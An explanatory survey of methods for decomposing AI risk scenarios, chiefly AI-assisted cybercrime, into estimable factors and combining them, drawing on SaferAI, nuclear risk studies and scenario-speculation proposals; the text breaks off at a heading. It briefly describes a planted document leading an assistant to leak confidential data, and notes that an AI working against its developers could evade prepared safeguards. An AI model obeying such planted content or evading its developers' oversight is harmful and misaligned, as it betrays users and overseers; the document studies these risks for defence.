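# Breaking AI risk scenarios into parts that can be estimated, and combining the parts into an overall risk

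## Why assessors break AI risk scenarios into parts

AI risk modelling means describing how an AI system could contribute to serious harm and estimating how likely and how large that harm would be. Most people who do it use decomposition. They split a risk scenario, which is a specified course of events from a source of danger to a harm, into events or quantities they can estimate separately, and then combine the estimates. Engineers developed this method for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors adopted it for AI recently, as models began to help with dangerous tasks and lawmakers began to ask developers for risk assessments.

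Before releasing a new model, a company might need to estimate how much damage it will add each year through cybercrime. The company cannot look this up, and even the present total is poorly known. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common danger thresholds for AI companies, starts from an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If a new model raised the world total by 1%, the extra $5 billion would be too small to detect given this uncertainty. Waiting for the data would not help much either, because as criminals take up AI for routine work, attacks made without it become too hard to find to serve as a comparison group. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which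 draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes this problem.

The question becomes approachable once someone splits it. The table does this for a single type of attack, with invented figures.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups attempting the attack | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million |
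| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $180 million |

Each of the first four rows is a factor, one estimated quantity in the risk model. The $100 million is the baseline, the level of risk without meaningful help from AI, and the additional $80 million is the uplift. No factor rises by more than a quarter, but the total rises by 80% because the increases multiply. Someone guessing at the total could easily miss that. Assessors can also use separate evidence for each factor: threat intelligence for the number of groups, tests on simulated company networks for the chance of success, and surveys of breach costs for the harm. A critic who disagrees with the result can point to the factor they think is wrong.

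### Capability, hazard, harm and risk

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A hazard is a source of danger, and a harm is the damage people suffer. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), the source of most later definitions, uses the ocean as an example of a hazard. Crossing the same ocean is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner Queen Elizabeth.

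AI companies have mostly been measuring dangerous capabilities. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual order of work. Staff think through plausible routes to harm, use these to choose thresholds, and design tests that show when a model is approaching a threshold.

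Such thresholds are hard to compare with one another, and harder still to relate to a level of harm. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber attack, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, is based on what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's is based on an outcome, which is that the model helps with attacks enough to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Neither wording includes a probability.

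There is the same gap between a benchmark score and a risk. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and the score describes only the model. Harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they target, and what defences are in place. Two models can get identical scores even if one is open only to vetted customers and anyone can download the other and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues represent this difference with a multiplier on expected harm. It is 1 for a model that the public can reach through the developer's servers, is below 1 for a model with restricted access, and can exceed 1 for a downloadable model.

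Even as a measure of capability, a test score sets only a lower bound, because a model may have abilities that testers failed to draw out, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Measuring only capabilities also makes it harder to decide on safeguards, because without a measurement of the risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give this as their first objection to current practice.

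*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk but much easier to evaluate, which gives capability thresholds a real advantage. A developer can run a benchmark on every new version of a model, but it can't run a trial to measure how much crime the model would cause in a year. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. A risk estimate can in turn help a company decide where to set its capability threshold.

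*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers use different and shifting baselines when they report how much risk a model adds. If each new model raises risk by 5% over what is already on the market, every release looks tolerable, but ten releases raise the risk by 63%.

### Putting risk into numbers

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario gets a line in a table with its description *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

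R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

If the analyst sorts the lines by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst, the running totals form a curve that shows the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage.

Most AI risk models rest on a simpler formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the general method that the research organisation SaferAI built and then applied to cyber attack, calculate risk as a product:

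risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The table above uses this formula, with frequency split into the number of groups and the attempts per group. For a whole domain such as cybercrime, the assessor calculates the product for each route to harm with and without AI, then adds up the differences.

Kaplan and Garrick thought the idea of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading because it can give very different risks the same value, and this objection still applies. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion and a certain loss of $1 million have the same product, but few people would treat them alike. The product is an average, and Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an average is not enough for a decision maker who cares more about the extremes. SaferAI still multiplies, but uses ranges instead of single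 figures. The result supports claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", each of which is a point on Kaplan and Garrick's curve.

### The tools, on one small example

Breaking a scenario into parts and combining them properly takes a few tools from probability theory. Most of these can be illustrated with one invented attack, in which an intruder has to get into a company's network and then run a malicious program there.

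Suppose that 30% of attempts get into the network, and that half of the intruders who get in manage to run the program. The 50% is a conditional probability, the probability of an event given that another has happened. The chain rule turns the two figures into the probability that both events happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

A longer attack adds more terms, each conditional on all the stages before it. The product is exact when every term is conditional in this way, but an unconditional figure can make it wrong. For example, an assessor might find in incident records that the program ran in 15% of all attempts, mistake this for the second term, and multiply it by 30%. The 15% already accounts for the difficulty of getting in, so the assessor counts that difficulty twice and gets 4.5% instead of 15%.

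Assessors may also need to explain where the 30% comes from. A fault tree starts from an event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. It joins the causes with AND gates, where every cause is necessary, and OR gates, where any one is enough. Suppose the intruder can trick an employee, which works 20% of the time, or exploit a software flaw, which works 12.5% of the time. If the two methods are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, so at least one works with probability 0.3.

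An event tree runs the other way, from a starting event forward through what might happen next. Once the program is running, the company's monitoring catches it in 60% of cases and no harm follows. In the other 40%, backups work three times out of four and the company suffers only a short interruption. Otherwise it loses its data. So 30% of these cases end in an interruption and 10% in lost data. Since the program runs in 15% of attempts, 1.5% of all attempts end in lost data.

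Suppose the 50% in the chain came from experts who were picturing an average attacker, but half the attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers get in 50% of the time and, once in, run the program 80% of the time. For the rest, the figures are 10% and 20%. The averages are still 30% and 50%, but the probability of both steps is 21% rather than 15%, because most of the attackers who get in are skilled. A Bayesian network represents this dependence in a diagram. Each variable is a node, with arrows from the variables that influence it and a table of conditional probabilities. Here, arrows would run from "skill" to both steps, and from the first step to the second.

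A single figure also does not show how little anyone may know about the quantity. Kaplan and Garrick separate frequency, a measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, a measure of someone's state of knowledge. To give probability a common scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing number 632 or lower. The share of attacks that succeed is a frequency. An expert who does not know that share can still spread probability over its possible values to form a probability distribution, such as one with 5% as the most likely value and a small chance of anything below 2% or above 12%.

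Monte Carlo simulation combines such distributions into a distribution for the result. Suppose attackers are equally likely to make 1,000 or 3,000 attempts a year, the success rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, and each success costs $1 million. The four possible totals are $20 million, $60 million, $100 million and $300 million. Their average, $120 million, doesn't show the one-in-four chance of $300 million. With a dozen factors that each vary continuously, nobody can list every combination, so a computer draws one value for each factor, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. These totals approximate the distribution of the result.

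### The Reactor Safety Study

The model for this approach is a study of nuclear accidents, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), produced by a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the team finished, American commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record was too short to show much about the meltdown rate. Even if the true rate had been as high as one meltdown in 500 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 200 would have been about two in three. The team wrote that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured".

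So the team broke the accident into parts. They used event trees to trace what could follow an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, depending on which safety systems then worked. They used fault trees to break the failure of each safety system down into failures of pumps, pipes and valves and errors by operators and maintenance crews, for which data existed. Combining the parts gave an estimate of about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year across the hundred reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980. The work took three years and about 70 person-years.

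The Commission later asked an outside group to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound, though one member doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to give high confidence in a very low probability. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had greatly understated the error bounds. They found that the data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team had dealt poorly with common causes of failure, such as a fire that disables several safety systems at once. The team's report was so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check a calculation from start to finish, and its executive summary, the part most people read, downplayed the uncertainty.

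The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the electric utilities, disputed part of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concludes that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Two months after the Commission disowned the study's executive summary, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history, Thomas Wellock notes that Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk. Both played a part at Three Mile Island, which showed that the team had examined the right kinds of failure, though one accident is little evidence of whether the figure of one in 20,000 was right.

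The most lasting point from the reviewers, Lewis and colleagues, was that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, so any such calculation stays open to revision. They were replying to the team's view that it was unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would change the overall result. Kaplan and Garrick later proposed a partial remedy, which was to add a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and give it a probability, using as evidence the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This does not identify the missing scenarios, but it requires the analyst to state how likely they are as a group.

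Reactors suited decomposition better than AI models do. Engineers could divide a reactor into components with separate functions, and they knew from use elsewhere how often a valve sticks. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into such parts, each with its own failure rate. Nor can anyone list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, since people put it to uses its developer never considered, and Wisakanto and colleagues stress that the system may itself discover new ones. They compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. AI assessors also lack failure data, whereas Rasmussen's team had many broken pumps to count, though no meltdowns.

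AI assessors avoid part of this problem by decomposing the activity that the AI system assists instead of the system itself. In a model of AI-assisted crime, for example, the parts are mostly the stages of the crime, and the AI system influences each stage. Criminals were carrying out these stages long before they had AI, so assessors have some known failure modes and some data to work with. This approach does not help when the scenario begins with the AI system's own conduct. Wisakanto and colleagues also conclude that assessors should place likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of looking for exact probabilities.

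### Credibility and tractability

An estimate built in this way has to be credible and tractable. Credibility is how much the estimate deserves to be believed, which depends on how closely it matches real events, how good its evidence is, how much it covers and how easily others can check its reasoning. Tractability is whether the estimates the model needs can be made with the available evidence, experts, money and time. A single guess at how much cybercrime AI will add next year is tractable but has almost no credibility. A model of every criminal group and every company's defences might be much more credible, but estimating all its inputs would be infeasible.

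Splitting a scenario helps with both demands at first. Whether a certain kind of group can write a certain kind of malicious program is a narrower question for an expert than what a year of crime costs, and there is often a relevant test. Splitting also makes the reasons behind an estimate easier to see. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures from their cyber models for decisions at this stage, but they published them so that other experts could find exactly where they disagree. Readers of the Reactor Safety Study had struggled to do this.

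Splitting a scenario further eventually makes the estimate harder to produce and more likely to leave something out. SaferAI's procedure for a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both the field of attack and AI well enough to do it. An expert who estimates the overall chance of getting into a network draws on experience of every way in, including those that no one has written down, while a fault tree includes only the branches that its author drew. If the example above had left out a third route that works 10% of the time, the true figure would be 37% rather than 30%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem and include a term for unlisted causes in their formulas, but they set it to zero for simplicity. They add that experts who answer narrow questions separately may each have a different attack in mind, so that their combined answers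 describe no attack that could really happen.

When factors influence one another, the assessor must also estimate those links, and the number of possible links grows faster than the number of factors. Jackson and colleagues count 10 possible pairs among five factors and 45 among ten. Most current models treat the factors as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Participants in their workshop doubted that the available data could support much more detail. They also worried that a finely divided model may look accurate while its result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

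## Choosing which scenarios to model

An assessor has to choose which scenarios to model before splitting them into factors. This choice is itself a decomposition. It divides everything that could go wrong in a domain, such as cybercrime, into separate courses of events, and the assessor models only some of them. A mistake here is hard to notice later, because the result doesn't show which scenarios are missing. Suppose a company correctly estimates that its new system will add $50 million of harm a year through AI-assisted phishing. If the system also adds $2 billion through attacks on power stations, which nobody modelled, the company will greatly underestimate the harm from the release, and may spend its whole safety budget on blocking phishing emails.

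A single detailed model can take experts a month, so modelling every scenario this way is impractical. Assessors can study a few scenarios closely or many roughly.

### From 560 combinations to nine

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI studied a few scenarios closely. They first decided to count only economic losses, so that every scenario would use the same unit, although a cyber attack can also damage reputations, cause distress or even kill people. They then described each attack by its actor (who attacks), target (who suffers) and vector (how the attack proceeds). They also considered the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence, but dropped both because the actor, target and vector largely determine them.

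They used existing lists where they could, so that others could repeat the procedure. For actors, they used a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). For targets, they used the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure sectors. For vectors, they started from seven types of attack in work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) on real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks.

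Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of five actor levels, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven types of attack. They then grouped the sectors into four broad categories by how attackers could get in, what they would want and what a disruption would do. They also found that some types of attack were too narrow, such as phishing, which is only one step in an attack. With help from cybersecurity experts, they defined whole attacks instead, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment.

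The team used four filters to reduce the combinations to nine. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference to the number of attacks, their success, or the strength of the defences attackers could take on. Finally, they removed near-duplicates.

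| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive business emails |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Theft of login details for sale to other criminals |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
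| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Organisations of interest to foreign states | Espionage |

The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the target, as do the two sabotage scenarios. The team kept both sizes to see whether AI helps attackers move up to larger, better-defended victims.

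Six of the nine scenarios concern organisations with money or valuable data, and none concerns transport or emergency services, which make up one of the team's four target categories. The targets are sectors of the economy, so an AI-written scam that takes a pensioner's savings has no obvious place in the list either. These gaps may not matter if such attacks are rare or AI adds little to them. But applying filters such as realism takes judgement, so another team could use the same four filters and choose different scenarios.

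Some crimes are also hard to divide into separate scenarios. A thief who sells login details is done once they are up for sale, but much of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them. Buyers can use them in many ways, but the team modelled only ransomware.

### Starting from the AI system

Wisakanto and colleagues think that assessors pay too much attention to commonly discussed risks, so they start from the AI system and look for the harms that each of its properties could lead to. Because an assessor can rarely have both breadth and depth, they choose breadth, on the grounds that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful for governing risk than an excellent answer to the wrong one. In the power station example, a rough estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion would have been more useful to the company than its exact figure for phishing.

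Wisakanto and colleagues call their procedure aspect-oriented hazard analysis. Assessors work through a taxonomy with four main categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about, such as biology. Affordances are the conditions that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are where the harm falls, whether on individuals, society or the natural world. Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for full coverage at the upper levels, but the hazards at the bottom are only examples, which assessors must extend for the system they are studying.

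Assessors carry out a bottleneck analysis for each aspect. They imagine that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed, and look for harms that become possible. For example, a chatbot that knows a lot about programming but cannot run programs could damage live servers if a customer connected it to them, even though it would know nothing new. Assessors look for harms from what the system does well, from its mistakes, and from combinations of the two, as when a system plans well but misjudges side effects. In more thorough versions, they also examine pairs of aspects for harms that neither would cause alone.

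Assessors then use event trees to work forwards from an aspect of the system and fault trees to work backwards from a harm. In one example, an AI assistant draws on a store of documents and accepts new ones from outside. Someone plants a misleading document, and the assistant later relies on it and sends confidential data to an outsider. An assessor who started from the leaked data would look for every way it could have got out, and might find routes that involve no planted document.

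Murray and colleagues describe the choice of scenarios that results from their general method as systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Just 20 aspects form 190 pairs, and each pair could suggest several scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues partly address this by having assessors sample the possible hazards instead of listing them all. Assessors can choose between a quick pass over the broad groups and a much longer study of single aspects and their interactions. This makes the work manageable, but coverage then depends on the assessors, who decide when they have sampled an aspect enough and write down why. Wisakanto and colleagues published their workbook as an early version, still in its first user tests, and left future studies to measure how much it covers and whether different assessors get consistent results.

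SaferAI had 560 combinations to deal with, so its method could have been overwhelming too. To narrow the choice, SaferAI favours types of attack that have happened before, while Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to put the potentially most severe harms first. SaferAI's approach would therefore rank ransomware against small companies above an unprecedented catastrophe, while the other approach would rank the catastrophe higher.

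### Attacks that nobody has seen

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have already happened, so it would tend to miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. They think this may be justified for the next 12 months, because novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over such a short period. Their argument is more convincing for the number of attacks than for the harm, since one new kind of catastrophe could do more harm than a year of ordinary crime. Their general method lists novelty as a reason to include a scenario, but novelty is not one of the four filters in the cyber study.

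Adding novel attacks to the list would also be difficult, because assessors have no record to start from. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If none has ever tried, the baseline is zero attackers, and any percentage increase still gives zero. The assessor has to estimate an absolute number instead. Murray and colleagues conclude that threats nobody has thought of require a different approach.

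*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately and repeatedly imagining new catastrophes and putting a price on each. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. The method is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst event on record can happen.

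A US government programme for terrorism insurance already sends insurers detailed stories of hypothetical attacks and asks them to estimate their losses. One story describes a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, and specifies the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write similar stories about AI, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The organisers would combine these figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publish the story and the result, and repeat the process.

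The insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimated losses but not probabilities, so the precedent covers only half of this task. Detail makes losses easier to estimate, since an insurer can count the insured buildings downwind, but it makes the probability harder to interpret. The chance of that bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, so a useful estimate has to cover a wider family of similar attacks, and someone has to decide how wide. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much of a story's detail is needed to judge frequency and severity.

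They also built a mathematical model of the process. The expected yearly loss from one type of catastrophe, *k*, is its frequency λₖ multiplied by its average cost ξₖ. An analyst who does no organised speculation still picks up some fraction πₖ of the risk from imagined events. Compared with an analyst who speculates, this person's estimate is off by

bias = Σ (πₖ − 1) × λₖ × ξₖ

Suppose the underwriters expect a certain catastrophe once in 100 years, at a cost of $50 billion, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. If the other analyst counts only a fifth of that loss, the bias is −0.8 × $500 million, an underestimate of $400 million. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the other analyst misses part of the risk. The bias is also measured against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. If they have set the frequency ten times too high, the true loss is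 $50 million a year, and the other analyst's estimate of $100 million is much closer than their $500 million.

This danger is the main reason to separate the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their frequency. Carpenter and colleagues consider a story so alarming that regulators would ban or delay an AI system if they believed the estimate. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, speculation can make the overall estimate less accurate. Such false alarms are most likely in the early rounds, when few other scenarios balance the alarming one. Calmer underwriters can correct the error if they cut their frequency estimate more sharply for more exaggerated stories. The overall estimate improves when this correction outweighs what the story adds to the running average.

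Carpenter and colleagues present the value of independence as a finding, but they assume from the start that the groups are independent and do not model how the underwriters become sceptical. They show that well-judged scepticism improves the estimate, but not that separating the groups produces such scepticism. A separate group could be just as frightened as the writers, or could dismiss a real danger because it has never happened.

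Even when writers speculate about new scenarios, Carpenter and colleagues expect them to favour ones that resemble familiar scenarios or suit their own expertise. They recommend using diverse teams and auditing how the teams work. The taxonomy from Wisakanto and colleagues could also help by giving writers starting points they would not have chosen themselves. If the scenarios are published, malicious people could learn from them, and an AI system working against its developers could avoid the actions its developers had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although outsiders then cannot check the estimates.

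### How much of the risk the scenarios cover

None of these procedures measures what share of the total risk the listed scenarios cover. That share matters when a decision depends on the total. Murray and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a limit for a whole domain and translate it into limits for the scenarios that represent it. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $10 billion of additional cybercrime a year. The limit for ransomware against small companies would be $500 million if that scenario represents 5% of the risk, and $2 billion if it represents 20%. A system that adds $1 billion through this scenario would exceed the first limit but not the second.

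SaferAI's team (Murray and colleagues) wanted its nine scenarios to cover a good part of the common and damaging attacks, but often had to narrow a scenario while building the model because experts could not estimate a broad one accurately. The ransomware scenarios, for example, cover break-ins through software that a company exposes to the internet, but not ransomware that arrives by phishing. Narrowing a scenario makes its estimate more credible but reduces the share of the risk it covers. That share also changes as attackers change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p was known for both locking and stealing its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it.

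For cybercrime, an assessor could at least compare the scenarios with a rough estimate of total harm, such as Anterola and colleagues' range of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If the baselines of the nine scenarios added up to $50 billion a year, they would cover between 5% and 50% of present harm. Even a precise share would be a poor guide to the harm that AI adds. The team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, so applying the same percentage increase to all other cybercrime would probably overstate the effect. This method would also miss entirely new attacks, which have no present harm to scale up.

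Wisakanto and colleagues search more broadly and cover more kinds of danger, but the breadth of their search doesn't show how much of the probability they cover. Their workbook counts scenarios by severity and likelihood, which shows where the assessors have looked. Ten entries in one cell could be ten versions of the same danger, because the taxonomy's categories overlap by design. Wisakanto and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting the highest risk level in each group of aspects instead of a sum. A missing scenario changes a group's result only if its risk level is higher than that of every scenario already listed there. This method helps assessors decide whether any single danger is intolerable, but it can't show whether many moderate dangers add up to a serious one.

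Carpenter and colleagues accept that some risk will always remain unimagined, and their model cannot estimate it. They recommend stopping when another round is no longer worthwhile, but that depends on what nobody has imagined yet. If several rounds in a row turn up nothing that changes the estimate, there may be little left to find, or the writers may all have the same blind spot. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that an analyst who has speculated at length may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk. Using Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios would at least put a figure on that risk. Without such a figure, the total for the listed scenarios is at best a lower bound on the overall risk.

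## Where to cut a scenario, and how finely

After choosing a scenario, assessors have to decide how to divide it. They could treat a ransomware attack as one event with one chance of success, as a dozen stages, or as hundreds of separate actions on a particular company's network. A model's granularity is how finely it divides the scenario. In SaferAI's general method, Murray and colleagues look for a granularity at which experts can estimate every factor and the model still resembles real events.

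In models of misuse, they split the frequency term of their risk formula into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI can draw in new criminals by making attacks easier and let existing criminals attack more often by giving them faster tools. They divide the chance of success into the most parts, since it is usually the most complicated factor and the most useful one for deciding which stage to defend.

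### What finer division gains and costs

Dividing a scenario more finely makes each question more self-contained. Someone estimating the chance that a whole ransomware attack succeeds has to think about the break-in, the spread through the network and the victim's backups all at once, but can ignore the rest when estimating only whether an intruder already inside can obtain administrator rights.

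Narrow factors are also easier to match to a single test. SaferAI ties each factor to one benchmark, either Cybench, a set of security puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts then estimate the factor at about five levels of performance on that benchmark. If a factor were so broad that it depended on both benchmarks, they would have to consider 25 combinations. But a cut can also isolate a step that has no suitable test. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues made the victim's payment a separate step, and many experts found it hard to judge from coding tasks how well an AI system would negotiate a ransom. They disagreed about this step more than about most others.

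Splitting an attack into steps also reveals its bottlenecks. In the same model, attackers without AI who have broken in run their malicious code successfully 50% of the time, and those who reach the stage of locking the victim's data succeed 80% of the time. Perfect help with running the code could therefore double the overall chance of success, while perfect help with locking the data could raise it by only a quarter.

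Finer division has drawbacks too. Besides leaving out more of the routes nobody has listed, it gives experts more chances to picture different attacks when they estimate different steps. Suppose attackers can take over a company's network in two ways. Tricking an employee gets them in 60% of the time, but leads to control in only 20% of those cases. Attacking a server gets them in 20% of the time, but leads to control in 80% of those cases. The first attack therefore succeeds 12% of the time and the second 16%. If the experts picture the employee when they estimate entry and the server when they estimate control, they multiply 60% by 80% and get 48%, which is far too high for either attack even though each estimate is right for the attack they had in mind.

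More factors also mean more work. In the ransomware study, experts estimated ten factors at five levels of AI performance, giving four numbers for each: a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. Each expert therefore gave 200 numbers in each of two rounds. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario. Doubling the number of factors would double the number of questions, even without asking how the factors affect one another. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling those links can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

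### SaferAI's stopping rules

Murray and colleagues use five rules of thumb to keep the estimate of the chance of success from becoming too complicated. They keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate it and until they have captured the different ways AI could help. By this standard, the ransomware model's lateral movement step, in which an intruder spreads from the first computer to others on the network, probably needed more splitting. The experts' estimates of how much AI would help with this step varied widely. An AI system might need little skill to help trick an employee but a great deal to help exploit a technical flaw, which made it hard to give one average for both.

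Intruders may also have to move several times, and the expert has to combine the chances of all the moves in their head. Suppose the first move works 80% of the time and, once a method has worked, each of two further moves works 95% of the time. The chance of completing all three is 72%. An expert who thinks only of the first move would answer 80%, and one who assumes that every move is as hard as the first would answer 51%. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such broad questions may produce poorer estimates.

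A chain of steps can give the wrong probability when the outcome of one step changes what the attacker does next. For example, suppose a stolen password belongs to an administrator in 20% of cases, which immediately gives the intruder full rights. In the other 80%, the intruder still has to obtain those rights, and succeeds 60% of the time. If the assessor treats this extra step as necessary for every intruder, the estimated chance of getting full rights is 60%, but the true figure is 20% + (80% × 60%) = 68%. The assessor can avoid this mistake by merging the steps and estimating how often an intruder with a stolen password ends up with full rights.

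Another rule is to leave out steps that help an attacker but are not necessary. Ransomware gangs often arrange to keep their access even if a computer restarts or someone changes a password, which security specialists call persistence. Murray and colleagues cite a finding that 82% of observed ransomware attacks in 2022 included persistence, but they left it out. Gangs now often demand a ransom within a day of breaking in and can finish without it. Including it as a required step with an 80% chance of success would have wrongly cut the estimated success rate by a fifth. However, if AI makes persistence easier and some attacks succeed as a result, the estimate misses that uplift.

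They also try not to count one failure twice. The ransomware model has no separate step for evading defences, because the estimated chance of running a malicious program already accounts for antivirus software blocking it. In some models, they set the chance that preparation succeeds, such as finding targets and acquiring tools, to 100%. A gang that fails at this stage never launches an attack, so the estimated number of attempts already reflects the failure. Good preparation still makes later stages more likely to succeed, and experts have to remember to include AI's help with preparation when they estimate those stages.

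Finally, they stop when there is data on the outcome of a step but not on its parts. In the ransomware model, about 30% of technically successful attacks end in a payment. Whether a victim pays depends on factors such as its backups, insurance and company policy. An assessor who split the step into these causes would replace one observed rate with several guesses, and might overlook a cause. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no comparable attack database, so experts have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. Assessors in that field therefore seldom have an observed rate to stop at.

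### Attack trees or broad tactics

An attack tree sets out the different sequences of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. SaferAI considered drawing one for a typical network of each kind of target, but Murray and colleagues rejected the idea for several reasons. One network cannot represent the different ways AI would help against many networks. For instance, an AI system that finds flaws in old software would help far more against a company that still runs that software than against one that does not. Data are also scarce for any particular network set-up. And a detailed tree might need more estimates than experts could provide, with so many conditional links that the model could overfit, meaning it would reproduce the quirks of a few cases instead of the general pattern.

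They chose MITRE ATT&CK instead, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as gaining initial access or stealing data, and specific techniques for achieving each one. The team preferred it to Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, a shorter list of stages, because the larger set can describe both a hobbyist's simple attack and a state's complex one. A tactic covers any method on any network, so an expert can allow for methods nobody has listed. For each scenario, the team kept the tactics whose failure would defeat the whole attack. The model of ransomware against small companies includes 11 of the 14.

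The team treats each tactic as something that either succeeds or fails. A model of this kind can't represent partial success, such as when an intruder gets in but leaves traces that make a later stage harder.

They split a tactic into techniques only if AI would help differently with each, and add only techniques that are essential to the scenario. They then have to decide how the techniques combine. Suppose two independent methods work 40% and 30% of the time. An attacker who can try both succeeds 58% of the time, but one who has to commit to a single method, and is equally likely to pick either, succeeds 35% of the time.

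The team does not split tactics that nearly always succeed. It also does not estimate AI's effect on steps that already work more than 85% of the time, since perfecting one of them could raise the overall chance of success by at most 18%. Omitting that effect is reasonable for a single step, but small effects can multiply across steps. If five steps each work 90% of the time, perfecting all five raises the overall chance by 69%.

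The team models state attackers more coarsely than criminals because less is known about how states would proceed. Criminal gangs attack many companies, and governments and security firms publish accounts of the gangs' methods. The methods of the most capable states are often unknown or vary greatly, so the team prefers to estimate a whole tactic, such as initial access, rather than speculate about techniques. The sabotage and espionage models therefore give less detail on how AI would help, although they cover the most capable attackers.

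### How errors build up

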